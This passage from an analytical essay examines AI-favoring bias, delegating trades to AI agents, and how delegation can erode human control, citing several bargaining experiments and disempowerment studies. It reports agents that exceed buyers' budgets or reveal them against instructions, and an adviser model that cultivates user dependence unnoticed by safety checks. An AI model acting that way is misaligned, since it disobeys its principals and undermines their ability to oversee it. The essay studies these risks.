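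The houses do not explain the difference. Barwick and colleagues compared the same properties when they offered a low rate and when they offered a high one, and controlled for renovations mentioned in the listings. To check whether sellers' own agents made less effort when commissions were low, they also compared houses that the same agent had listed in the same year for nearly the same fee but with different rates for the buyer's agent. The 5-point gap remained. This is better real-market evidence about equally good offers than anything yet available on AI deciders.

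New brokerage firms that charged low commissions were less likely to grow than those that charged high ones, even though sellers were getting a similar service for less. A 1983 report from the US Federal Trade Commission's Los Angeles office had warned that steering might make price competition "a potentially unsuccessful competitive strategy". However, low prices failed because the low commission itself put buyers' agents off. Barwick and colleagues did not test whether a seller could make up for a low commission by asking less for the house, which would be a closer parallel to the woman cutting the price of her desk.

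Paying the usual commission did help, which makes the higher rate a kind of fee for access. A seller who paid 5 percent in total instead of 4 gave up $4,790 on the average house. Sellers who refused to pay the higher rate waited twenty days longer to sell, measured from first listing. By Barwick and colleagues' estimate of the cost of owning a home, twenty days cost roughly $1,400, so a seller who was able to wait may well have saved money. But low-commission houses were also 5 percentage points more likely to take six months or more to sell, a delay that would cost about $12,700. The risk was worst for people who needed the money from one house to buy the next.

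The strength of the steering varied. Low-commission houses did worse when more of the houses around them offered high commissions, presumably because agents had other houses to show their clients, and when a new, independent firm had listed them. The biggest firms were the least willing to buy low-commission houses for their clients, and Barwick and colleagues estimate that this alone could explain about 40 percent of the reduction in those houses' chance of selling. A handful of companies may come to supply most buying assistants, and a bias in one company's assistant could have a similar reach.

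*Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025) provides newer evidence of steering, from across the United States. The study covered 265,000 listings in 30 markets between June 2021 and February 2022, according to McCombs School of Business' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*. It grouped houses by how the commission compared with the going rate in each market. Houses in the lowest group were 51 percent less likely to sell than those at the going rate, and took 33 percent longer to sell than those in the highest group, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study finds real estate agents steer buyers away from low-commission homes*. These effects are far larger than the ones in Massachusetts, possibly because the lowest group offered much less than usual. In Austin, for example, that group offered below 2 percent when the going rate was 3 percent. Differences between the houses could also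 account for some of the gap. Either way, steering continued after online listings let buyers look for houses themselves.

Owners who sell their homes without an agent are closer still to unassisted people. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2009) compared homes in Madison, Wisconsin, that owners advertised themselves on the website FSBOMadison.com with homes that agents listed in their shared database. Barwick and colleagues report that the owners who sold for themselves got about the same price, saved $1,625, or roughly 0.8 percent of the price, and waited sixteen days longer. Agents may have steered clients away from these houses, but the website may also have reached fewer buyers. If it did, part of the delay came from going without a useful service, which is closer to losing in fair competition than to being excluded.

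Steering is not a perfect match for AI-favoring bias either. Buyers' agents had a motive, since they earned more from some houses than from others, while a language model gains nothing by favoring AI prose. The agents were supposed to be working for the buyers, who had no reason to care about the commission. That weakens the case for calling steering a fair contest for the agents' attention, which the sellers who paid more deserved to win.

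The Massachusetts sellers lost time and some lost sales, but those who sold got a normal price. This fits the bargaining model, in which refusals hardly affect the price until they are common. A 12 percent longer wait would mean around one buyer in ten was unavailable to them. An AI bias on that scale would be a nuisance to unassisted people but would not threaten their standing in the market.

### A separate cause with a familiar effect

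An intermediate view fits this evidence better than either extreme. The bias is a separate cause from competition. It comes from a fault in the decision-maker, it can harm people whose work is as good as anyone's, and developers could remove it without making AI less capable. The home sales show that intermediaries can pass over good offers for years without the market stopping them. Calling all of this competition would obscure that the buyer loses too.

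A bias against unassisted human work usually makes displacement happen sooner or go further. Where AI is improving quickly, people lose work a few months or years earlier than they otherwise would. Where people would have kept a small advantage, they can lose the work for good, and their skills may then decline until the advantage is gone. The bias would be a separate route mainly where human work stayed about as good as AI work for a long time, most decision-makers shared the bias, and people could neither lower their prices nor get AI help.

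The last of these conditions is currently the hardest to meet. Someone who wants to avoid the bias can usually have a chatbot write for her, and she may soon be able to have an agent sell for her too. The harm from exclusion would then depend, for most people, less on how biased the deciders are than on what people give up by letting an AI system act for them.

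## The argument that delegation preserves human influence

In the earlier bargaining example, a woman with a desk worth 100 could expect 38.3 less for it when four buyers in five refused to deal with her. If an AI agent could win those buyers back, she would gain by paying anything up to 38.3 for it. The case for delegation extends this reasoning to everyone. If markets come to favor AI systems, people can have AI systems deal for them and collect the benefit. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

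1. AI-favoring bias falls on people who use no AI, not on people as such.
2. Anyone can appoint an AI agent.
3. The agent pursues its principal's aims.
4. What the agent gains goes to its principal.
5. People who delegate therefore keep their influence.

The premise about bias has fair support when the decision-maker reads only text. The models in the product experiments never saw who was selling, so an individual seller using a chatbot would have had the same advantage as a company using one. The premise has less support when people decide, because participants offered less to bargaining partners labeled AI, even when those partners might have been acting for someone.

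The premise that anyone can appoint an agent would be false in a closed market whose operators kept the best agents for themselves. It is closer to true in open markets, but many people who could appoint an agent won't. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, mostly by choice, and delegation can't preserve their influence unless they change their minds.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The most general form of the argument comes from research on AI safety. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considers a world in which people compete with unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that whatever strategy such a system uses to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if people can later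 use it for whatever they decide they want, as money is more flexible than a warehouse full of desks.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then "steal" the second player's strategy by copying it, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

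Christiano calls it an assumption because an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor depends on it. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1 percent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99 percent, split equally among 99 groups. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each can expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people as a whole can expect to keep 99 percent.

A seller copies the strategy by appointing an agent as good as her rivals' agents. If a rival wins sales because his agent answers buyers at midnight, hers can do the same. But copying the strategy only preserves the shares that people start with. An agent can manage someone's house and savings well, but it has little to work with if her only asset was her labor and nobody wants to hire her anymore.

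People also have to be able to copy the strategy. Wei Dai, in a comment on Christiano's post, objected that an AI system that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes. One common mistake is to reject a subtle strategy after misunderstanding it, and an unaligned AI has no user who could hold it back in this way.

Christiano replied that he meant something closer to telling the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than an instruction like "start a car company". The AI would work out the rest, using all the knowledge available to unaligned systems about which resources are worth having. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow instructions when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that he meant what users would want on reflection, which may differ from what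 they ask for.

The same tension can arise in the sale of a desk. If the woman tells her agent to accept nothing below $150, an obedient agent will turn down every offer for a desk worth $100. If she tells it to get her a good deal, it may sell the desk for $95, and she will be better off even though the agent chose the price. The more an agent protects her from her mistakes, the less her own decisions determine the outcome. She may be happy with that, but even if agents pursue their principals' aims, as the argument assumes, the principals could have a lot of say or very little.

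Christiano also admitted worrying that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Anyone who did this would have delegated without keeping any influence.

### Cheaper searching and bargaining

Economists have a more practical reason to expect people to benefit from agents. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that transaction costs shape how firms and markets organize (MIT IDE, *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*). These are the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep to them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. The fall could be large because many transaction costs are labor costs and AI makes that labor cheaper, according to slides by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues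 (2025) for a talk on the same work. MIT IDE gives the example of a person who has an AI agent find an apartment instead of hiring a broker.

Suppose the woman needs four hours to photograph her desk, answer messages and wait for buyers. If she values her time at $20 an hour, a $100 sale leaves her $20 better off. An agent that charges $5 and does three hours of the work would leave her $75 better off. If she valued her time at $30 an hour, she would not sell the desk without the agent, but with it she would gain $65. Agents could therefore bring people into markets they now avoid, even if no decider is biased.

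Shahidi and colleagues expect users to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort the agent saves them. Someone who sells an item for $95 through an agent when she could have got $100 herself may have made a sensible choice, so a lower price does not always mean that the agent has failed. The slides also list a counterpoint, Kurt Vonnegut's essay on buying envelopes, in which he enjoys the errand and so would not want an agent to save him the trip.

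Lower transaction costs can also create problems. If sending offers costs almost nothing, buyers may receive thousands of them, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues call these problems congestion and price obfuscation, and leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. A firm that earns money from an agent may also want something different from the person who uses it. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to "design, integrate, and monetize agents", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will there be a Coasean singularity?* (2025).

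### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested delegation on 243 people, who traded colored chips in groups of three. Each player knew what each color was worth to them, but not what it was worth to the others. Suppose one player values a blue chip at 20 cents, another values it at 90, and both value a green chip at 50. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

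Players took turns proposing trades, which the other two could accept or decline. Each group played three games of nine turns, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not alter or veto it. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three kinds of help, and players chose each turn whether to use it. They could not see whether the others were using it. Their bonuses, which averaged $4.50, depended on their gains.

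Zhu, Thain and colleagues scored each group by how much of the largest possible gain it achieved, as a percentage. In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI had averaged 53.7 percent. The table shows how the groups with AI compared.

| Kind of help | Change in group score, in points | Proposals made with AI | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 55% | 44% |
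| Coach | +2.6 | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 49% | 19% |

The remaining 21 percent of players preferred no AI help.

Only the delegate came close to a clear benefit. Its 8.4-point gain would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but not after correcting for the other two. Individual players gained an average of 2.8 points in delegate games. Adjusting for the third of players who never let the delegate make a proposal raises this to 4.3 points, though the data are also consistent with no gain. The 8.4-point figure also looks somewhat too high. It implies a score of about 62 percent for groups that used the delegate for only half of their proposals, while groups made up entirely of agents scored 59.5 percent in simulation.

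Zhu, Thain and colleagues think the delegate did better because players could not interfere with it. When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they changed it 29 percent of the time, more often reducing the size of the trade than increasing it. Only 31 percent revised an offer after hearing from the coach.

This explanation is incomplete. Trades from AI-assisted proposals were worth almost the same in adviser and delegate games. The larger difference was in proposals people made by hand, which created about 16 percent more value in delegate games. Interference with the AI's advice cannot directly explain that difference. The adviser was also at a disadvantage because players had 60 seconds for each turn and spent about ten of them waiting for it to reply. Longer turns might have led to a different ranking.

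The experiment also offers some evidence about unassisted people who trade among agents. In delegate games, players who made every proposal by hand scored 21.8 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for those who used the delegate and 17.9 percent for players in the earlier experiment. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the agents' good offers improved trade for everyone, but warn that skilled bargainers may have been the ones who chose to play by hand. Adviser games had about as many accepted AI proposals, of about the same quality, yet people who played by hand in those games did no better than players in the earlier experiment. It is therefore doubtful that the delegates helped unassisted players, but there is no sign that they harmed them.

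It is harder to tell whether the delegate did what its principals wanted. The game gave every player the same aim, to end up with more valuable chips, and players could not give the delegate instructions, so it could hardly pursue the wrong aim. But many players evidently wanted something besides money. One who preferred the adviser liked having "full control", and players who made trades smaller may have wanted them to look fair or feel safe. Players could not act on such wishes through the delegate.

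### The same earnings from different conduct

An agent can earn as much as its principal would have and still bargain in a way the principal would not have chosen. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found differences of this kind in the chip game when they compared 216 people with two language models from 2024 and a program built for the game. The program estimated what the other players would accept and revised its estimates after each response.

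With three colors of chip, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent. The people tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed trades that gained them little or lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these trades. The purpose-built program asked for more than it gave and was often refused, but its groups scored highest, between 74 and 80 percent.

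GPT-4o's score may have depended on which agents it played with. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, language models and purpose-built programs in one group, so an agent that gave away chips on its own turn had partners who were equally generous on theirs. Against a hard bargainer, GPT-4o might have given chips away and received little in return, and a principal who looked only at the 62 percent figure would not see that risk.

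The people in the experiment also wanted different things. When they described their strategies afterward, 112 responses mentioned maximizing profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. One player "aimed to be fair and reasonable". An agent that bargained hard for this player might have earned more but done something the player would have been embarrassed to do in person. Qian and colleagues recommend checking whether an agent's strategy fits its principal's intent, tolerance for risk and sense of fair dealing, as well as how much it earns.

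### An office market run by agents

The people in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real belongings to sell and could tell their agents how to behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then traded with one another on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

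Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

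The average price was $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost people 12 or 13 percent on a typical deal. In the desk example, a seller's price falls by 13 percent only when about seven buyers in ten refuse to deal with her, though she also waits longer to sell. An agent can therefore get someone into a market and still leave her with a price as low as exclusion by most buyers would. Anthropic cautions that it may have overstated the gap, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

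The employees hardly seemed to notice, giving deals by Opus an average fairness rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. But fairness ratings don't measure whether a seller could have got more, since a buyer and a seller can both think $38 is fair for a broken bike. People's rankings of their results from all four markets come closer to measuring that. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split could easily be chance, but it would also be unsurprising if most people could tell which was better, so it is weak evidence either way.

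The agents followed some wishes closely. An employee named Rowan asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in both its listings and its haggling. Instructions about how hard to bargain made less difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got higher prices, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. One man ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, presumably because the short interview used to brief his agent hadn't covered the first one. Another wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, and prices don't measure how well his agent served that wish.

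Other research suggests that instructions do matter. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and co-authors in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly, and they reflected differences between the people who wrote the prompts. If instructions have little effect, principals have less control than the case for delegation assumes, but if they have a large effect, people who write them badly will get worse deals, much as people who are bad at haggling do now.

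Project Deal shows that delegation can work among cooperative colleagues, and nearly half of those asked said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company that sells both models used, they were trading with people they might see at work, and they had little reason to cheat.

### Weak agents and broken budgets

When a buyer gives an agent a spending limit, the agent either keeps to it or exceeds it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest price it could without exceeding a budget. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and had to make as much profit as it could without selling below that cost.

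To measure the cost of a weaker agent, Zhu, Sun and colleagues first had DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, act for both buyer and seller. Then they replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2 percent more. Sellers with a weaker agent accepted prices 7 to 14 percent lower. Profit can fall by a much larger percentage than price. A dealer who buys a desk for $80 and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 70 percent of her profit.

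In these simulations, weaker agents cost sellers far more than they cost buyers, but in Project Deal the losses were about the same for both. The woman selling the desk may therefore lose more from having a poor agent than her buyer would, though this could depend on the goods and on what each side knows.

Some agents also broke their instructions by going over the buyer's budget. The smaller Qwen model did so about 12 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 about 6 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 less than 2 percent. No model went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, so all the breaches affected buyers who could not afford the full price. Better negotiators were not always more obedient, since OpenAI's o3, the strongest overall, went over budget 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

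Some agents acting for buyers with plenty of money told the seller their budget, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary, and then paid more than the listed price. Agents with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest discount rates differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Part of this gap follows from the rules, since an agent whose budget is below the retail price has to get a discount to buy anything. But an agent told to get the lowest price has not followed that instruction if it stops haggling as soon as a price fits the budget.

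All nine models are now old, and current ones may obey budgets more reliably. But people with weaker agents still lost money in Project Deal, which used newer models. The loss was 12 or 13 percent of the average price for both buyers and sellers, well above what buyers lost in these simulations and near the top of the range for sellers. The goods in Project Deal were much cheaper, so this came to only two or three dollars an item.

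### Competition, legal duties and audits

If better agents get better prices, people who can afford them will gain at the expense of people who cannot, and the gate tax could rise as people try to outspend each other on agents. Defenders of delegation can reply that competition makes good models cheap. The gain from a better agent is also limited. If a free agent can sell a desk for $95 and no buyer would pay more than $100, a perfect agent could add at most $5.

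The delegation argument is stronger for search than for haggling. Everyone can have an agent that finds willing buyers quickly, but when two agents divide the same gain, a larger share for one side leaves less for the other. Cheap agents could improve every year and still get worse deals than expensive ones that had improved just as much. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen model and found that larger ones tended to get better deals as both buyers and sellers. Competition would close the gap only if extra ability eventually stopped making much difference to the price.

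A weak agent could still be better than no agent. None of these experiments directly compared people who used a weak agent with people who bargained alone against the same strong opponent. The closest evidence comes from the chip game, where players who made their own proposals did at least as well as those who delegated. However, an unassisted seller might face deciders that favor AI text, which those players did not.

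Agents that disregard their principals' wishes need different remedies. Better instructions would help with some failures. For example, a longer interview might have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. Other failures need a limit the agent cannot override, such as a bank card that declines any payment above the budget. Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose a veto window, in which an agent's deal goes ahead unless the principal stops it within a set time. This would restore some control, but people who felt they had to check every deal would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

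Legal duties could address the problem of AI agents that serve someone other than their principals. Human agents commonly owe their principals loyalty, but an AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a license, so the duty would have to fall on the company that supplies it. Anthropic says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. Zhu, Thain and colleagues likewise note that it is unclear whether the principal, the system or its developers would bear the blame for a bad deal.

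Duties alone may not be enough. American real estate agents steered buyers they were supposed to work for away from houses with low commissions. A company that supplies shopping agents would face a similar temptation if a furniture chain paid it for every desk sold. A ban on such payments might be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, because payments leave records and a court would not have to work out why the agent recommended a particular desk.

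People cannot complain about losses they don't notice, so the third remedy is to have someone else look for the losses. Project Deal is a model for such audits, because Anthropic gave the same people's belongings to different agents and compared the prices. Anthropic found 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A woman selling one desk could not discover this from her own sale, since a low price might mean that few people wanted a desk that week. A consumer group could detect the difference by sending matched items through several companies' agents, much as researchers send matched résumés to employers.

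An audit of prices would not show whether an agent had served the man who wanted to seem nice, or whether an agent had revealed a buyer's budget if the buyer paid no more as a result. Auditors would also have to read a sample of the negotiations and compare them with what the principals had asked for. Their findings would help only people who could leave a bad agent. The woman could switch to another company's agent if she could afford a better one. She could sell the desk herself only if she still knew how and buyers were still willing to deal with someone who had no agent.

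## The argument that delegation hollows out direct participation

Suppose the woman tells her agent to sell everything in her garage for the best price it can get. Overnight the agent sells the desk for $100. She later learns that it turned down a neighbor who offered $80 because his daughter needed a desk for college, an offer she would gladly have accepted.

She kept the proceeds of the sale. She lost control over the decision, because the agent picked a buyer she would not have picked and gave her no chance to object. She also lost direct participation, which means dealing with others oneself, using one's own judgment. A person can keep control without participating. If the agent had needed her approval for each sale, she would have decided who got the desk without haggling with anyone.

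*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines human agency as people's capacity to pursue the goals they value "in the way they desire". By that standard, the sale reduced the woman's agency, although it earned her $20 more than she would have accepted. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) favors "tool AI" (specialized systems that people use to solve particular problems) over agents that make decisions for them, on the grounds that tools extend human agency while agents replace it. That distinction is slightly too simple, because a person has more control with an agent that asks her before every sale than with a chatbot if she follows all its suggestions.

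### How control could become nominal

The case against relying on delegation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A principal controls an agent only if she can judge its work and can do without it.
2. Delegating wears down the skill she needs to judge it.
3. Exclusion takes away her ability to do without it, because deciders stop accepting offers that no agent presents.
4. Her control therefore becomes nominal. She can still give instructions, but she cannot tell whether the agent followed them, and she cannot leave if it did not.

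A principal in this position may still have to answer for what the agent does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes rules for how people and AI systems should hand tasks to one another, warns of a "moral crumple zone", a person who has no meaningful control over an outcome but takes the blame for it because she is in the delegation chain.

### Losing the skill to judge an agent

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less practice its human operators get, so they are least ready to step in when they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to people who supervise AI agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes "approval fatigue", in which its user stops paying attention to what she is approving. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and records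 of their actions faster than users can read them. Experienced programmers cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says.

Mitchell and colleagues think this could get worse over time. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent, tired users' quick approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to approve. They have not observed this feedback loop in a deployed system.

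Their evidence that people stop paying attention is stronger than their evidence that people permanently lose skills. They cite early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but this might only mean the model was doing more of the work. Most of their examples come from programming and writing, and a seller may forget how to haggle more quickly or more slowly than a programmer forgets how to check code.

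*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) categorizes scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work. In 1,420 of these scenarios (17 percent), workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. This suggests the risk arises in many kinds of jobs, but a count of scenarios doesn't measure how often workers actually do this.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient even though together they erode a person's skill. It also considers this kind of loss the easiest to reverse, since in principle a person only has to start practicing again. But an excluded seller might not be able to practice selling without an agent, because she would need buyers willing to deal with someone who has none.

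People who have always had an agent would have no earlier skills to recover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that beginners in many fields learn by repeating small tasks, and that these tasks are the most likely to go to AI agents first. It suggests that systems should sometimes give people work that an agent could do more efficiently, to avoid a future in which the principal "is able to delegate, but not accurately judge the outcome".

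Mitchell and colleagues list other remedies. A user could record her own view before seeing the agent's. The woman, for example, might write down who should get the desk and for how much. Developers could also plant errors in an agent's output to see whether its user catches them. But early research suggests that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI, and monitoring employees' attention is a form of surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms that keep strict human oversight would probably lose ground to firms that give it up.

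One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents demand more attention, because a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorize. This reply is stronger for complicated tasks than for everyday purchases. A buyer can notice that a desk wobbles without following the reasoning of the agent that bought it. But he can't notice a better desk that the agent never showed him, and participants in Anthropic's Project Deal rated a weaker agent's deals as fair as those of a stronger agent that got better prices.

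### What an agent can take when its principal has no fallback

Even a principal who notices that her agent serves her badly needs somewhere else to go. In the earlier bargaining model, a seller whom every buyer accepts can expect to get 90.9 for a desk worth 100. Suppose an agent brings back every buyer who would refuse her alone, and has no other effect on the sale. If only one company supplies such agents, the most it can charge her up front is the difference the agent makes:

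highest fee = expected value with the agent − expected value without it

| Buyers who would accept her alone | Value without the agent | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.9 | 0 |
| Half | 76.9 | 14.0 |
| One in five | 52.6 | 38.3 |
| None | 0 | 90.9 |

The company could charge the whole amount only if it could set a price and refuse to negotiate, as software companies usually do with individual customers. If she and the company could bargain as equals, they would split the difference, and she would pay 7.0 if half of buyers would accept her alone, or 19.1 if one in five would.

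The same limit applies to bad service. If the agent is free but sends her desk to buyers who pay its supplier a commission, this costs her 30 and leaves her with 60.9. If half of buyers would deal with her without an agent, she does better by dismissing it and selling the desk herself for an expected 76.9. If only one in five would, she keeps the agent, because selling alone would bring an expected 52.6. The supplier has a reason to follow her instructions only as long as it could lose her as a customer by ignoring them.

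Losing her skill would weaken her position further. Suppose she is so out of practice that buyers would value the desk at only 80 when she presents it herself. If half of them would deal with her without an agent, her expected value without one falls from 76.9 to 61.5. The highest fee the company can charge then more than doubles, from 14.0 to 29.4, even if it does not improve its agent.

Competition between suppliers changes this considerably. If two companies offer equally good agents that cost 5 to run, neither can charge much more than 5, because she would switch to the other. She keeps nearly 86 even if four buyers in five would refuse to deal with her without an agent. She can also dismiss an agent that ignores her wishes, even if she can't sell anything herself. The premise that control requires being able to do without an agent is therefore too strong, since being able to replace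 any particular agent may be enough.

This protection is weaker if switching is costly. An agent that has spent years learning what she likes may be hard to replace. If moving to a rival that charges 5 would cost her another 10 in time and mistakes, her current supplier can charge up to 15. Being able to sell alone lowers that limit slightly if half of buyers would accept her, because she would then sell alone rather than pay more than 14.0. Switching also doesn't help if every supplier's agent has the same fault, which is more likely if they all build on a few underlying models. She also has to be able to tell which agent is better, or know someone who can, so the loss of skill weakens competition too.

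### How often people hand over their judgment

The largest study of people giving up control to an AI system looked at chatbot conversations, not deals made by agents. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Actions others take on her behalf also count, so the definition would cover an agent selling her desk to the wrong buyer.

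A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or a user asks it to make one important decision after another. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale. The table gives approximate rates from a summary by Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors work.

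| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against her own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and later said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard this rate as a lower bound, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

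The problem was concentrated in personal matters. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 1.2 percent of those about business and finance. People may have fewer values at stake in a sale than in a breakup, or they may be less inclined to ask a chatbot what they should want from a sale. Either way, the study offers little evidence that people are losing their judgment in market dealings. It also examined conversations one at a time, so it could not detect skills fading over months.

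Users usually asked for what they got, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their agency, with Claude going along instead of redirecting them. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values. If people like handing over decisions and only regret it later, competition between suppliers could favor agents that take over more than their users would want on reflection.

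Sharma and colleagues expect human-AI teams to outcompete people working alone, and this is how they connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. But they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured, and think it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, a translator can have accurate beliefs and act on her own values but still have no clients. The low rates in the table are therefore weak evidence against the broader risk.

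They also do not regard every loss of skill as disempowering. They give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. By their definition, this loss disempowers her only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act according to her values.

### Comparing life with advice and life without it

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a similar example to make the opposite point. A driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, he follows every turn it gives and couldn't work out the route alone. His goals haven't changed, but he has lost the habit of overruling the assistant. Oberman asks what the driver could still be sure of if the advice turned bad, while Sharma and colleagues would ask whether he still gets where he wants to go.

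In Oberman's mathematical model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. That fraction, his reliance, changes from one round to the next:

next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

Cultivation is how much a message encourages dependence, for instance through flattery, and decay is how quickly the habit fades. A person's power is the result he can guarantee whatever the adviser tells him. Oberman bases this definition of power on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

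The disempowerment index then compares two values, both measured by what the person wanted at the start:

index = what he could attain alone at the start − what he can expect under the advice now

Oberman shows that the index equals two losses minus a credit. The first loss, called displacement, is how much worse a person could now do alone because his situation has changed. The second is how much less he can guarantee because he relies on an adviser. The credit applies when his adviser treats him better than the worst adviser would.

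Suppose, using invented figures, that the woman could earn 90 selling alone when she first took advice, and could still earn 90 if the adviser disappeared. She now relies on the adviser so much that a hostile one could limit her to 60, but hers is helpful and she earns 95. Displacement is 0, her guarantee has fallen by 30, and the credit is 35. The index is therefore −5, so she is better off than she was alone. The parts of the index matter as well as the total, because her earnings can rise while her security against a bad adviser falls.

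An adviser can increase a person's reliance without wanting power. In Oberman's simplest example, each message that cultivates dependence slightly lowers the adviser's approval now but raises it in every later round, because people who already defer to the adviser question it less. With the numbers Oberman chose, cultivating dependence is never worthwhile for the adviser if the person's reliance is reset after 15 rounds, but it is if the reset comes after 16. With no limit on the number of rounds, the adviser's best policy is to cultivate dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows it about 47 percent of the time, and a safety check on the first day would find nothing wrong.

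The results assume that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, that the person's goals never change, and that he completely ignores any advice he doesn't follow. The last assumption rules out someone who hears "turn left", guesses that there is traffic ahead and finds a third route. Oberman also leaves out one of the main worries about delegation, the decay of skills through disuse, which would add a loss that neither a limit on influence nor a regular reset could prevent. The model doesn't cover deciders who turn unassisted people away unless one builds their refusals into the person's situation.

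### Taking part as something of value in itself

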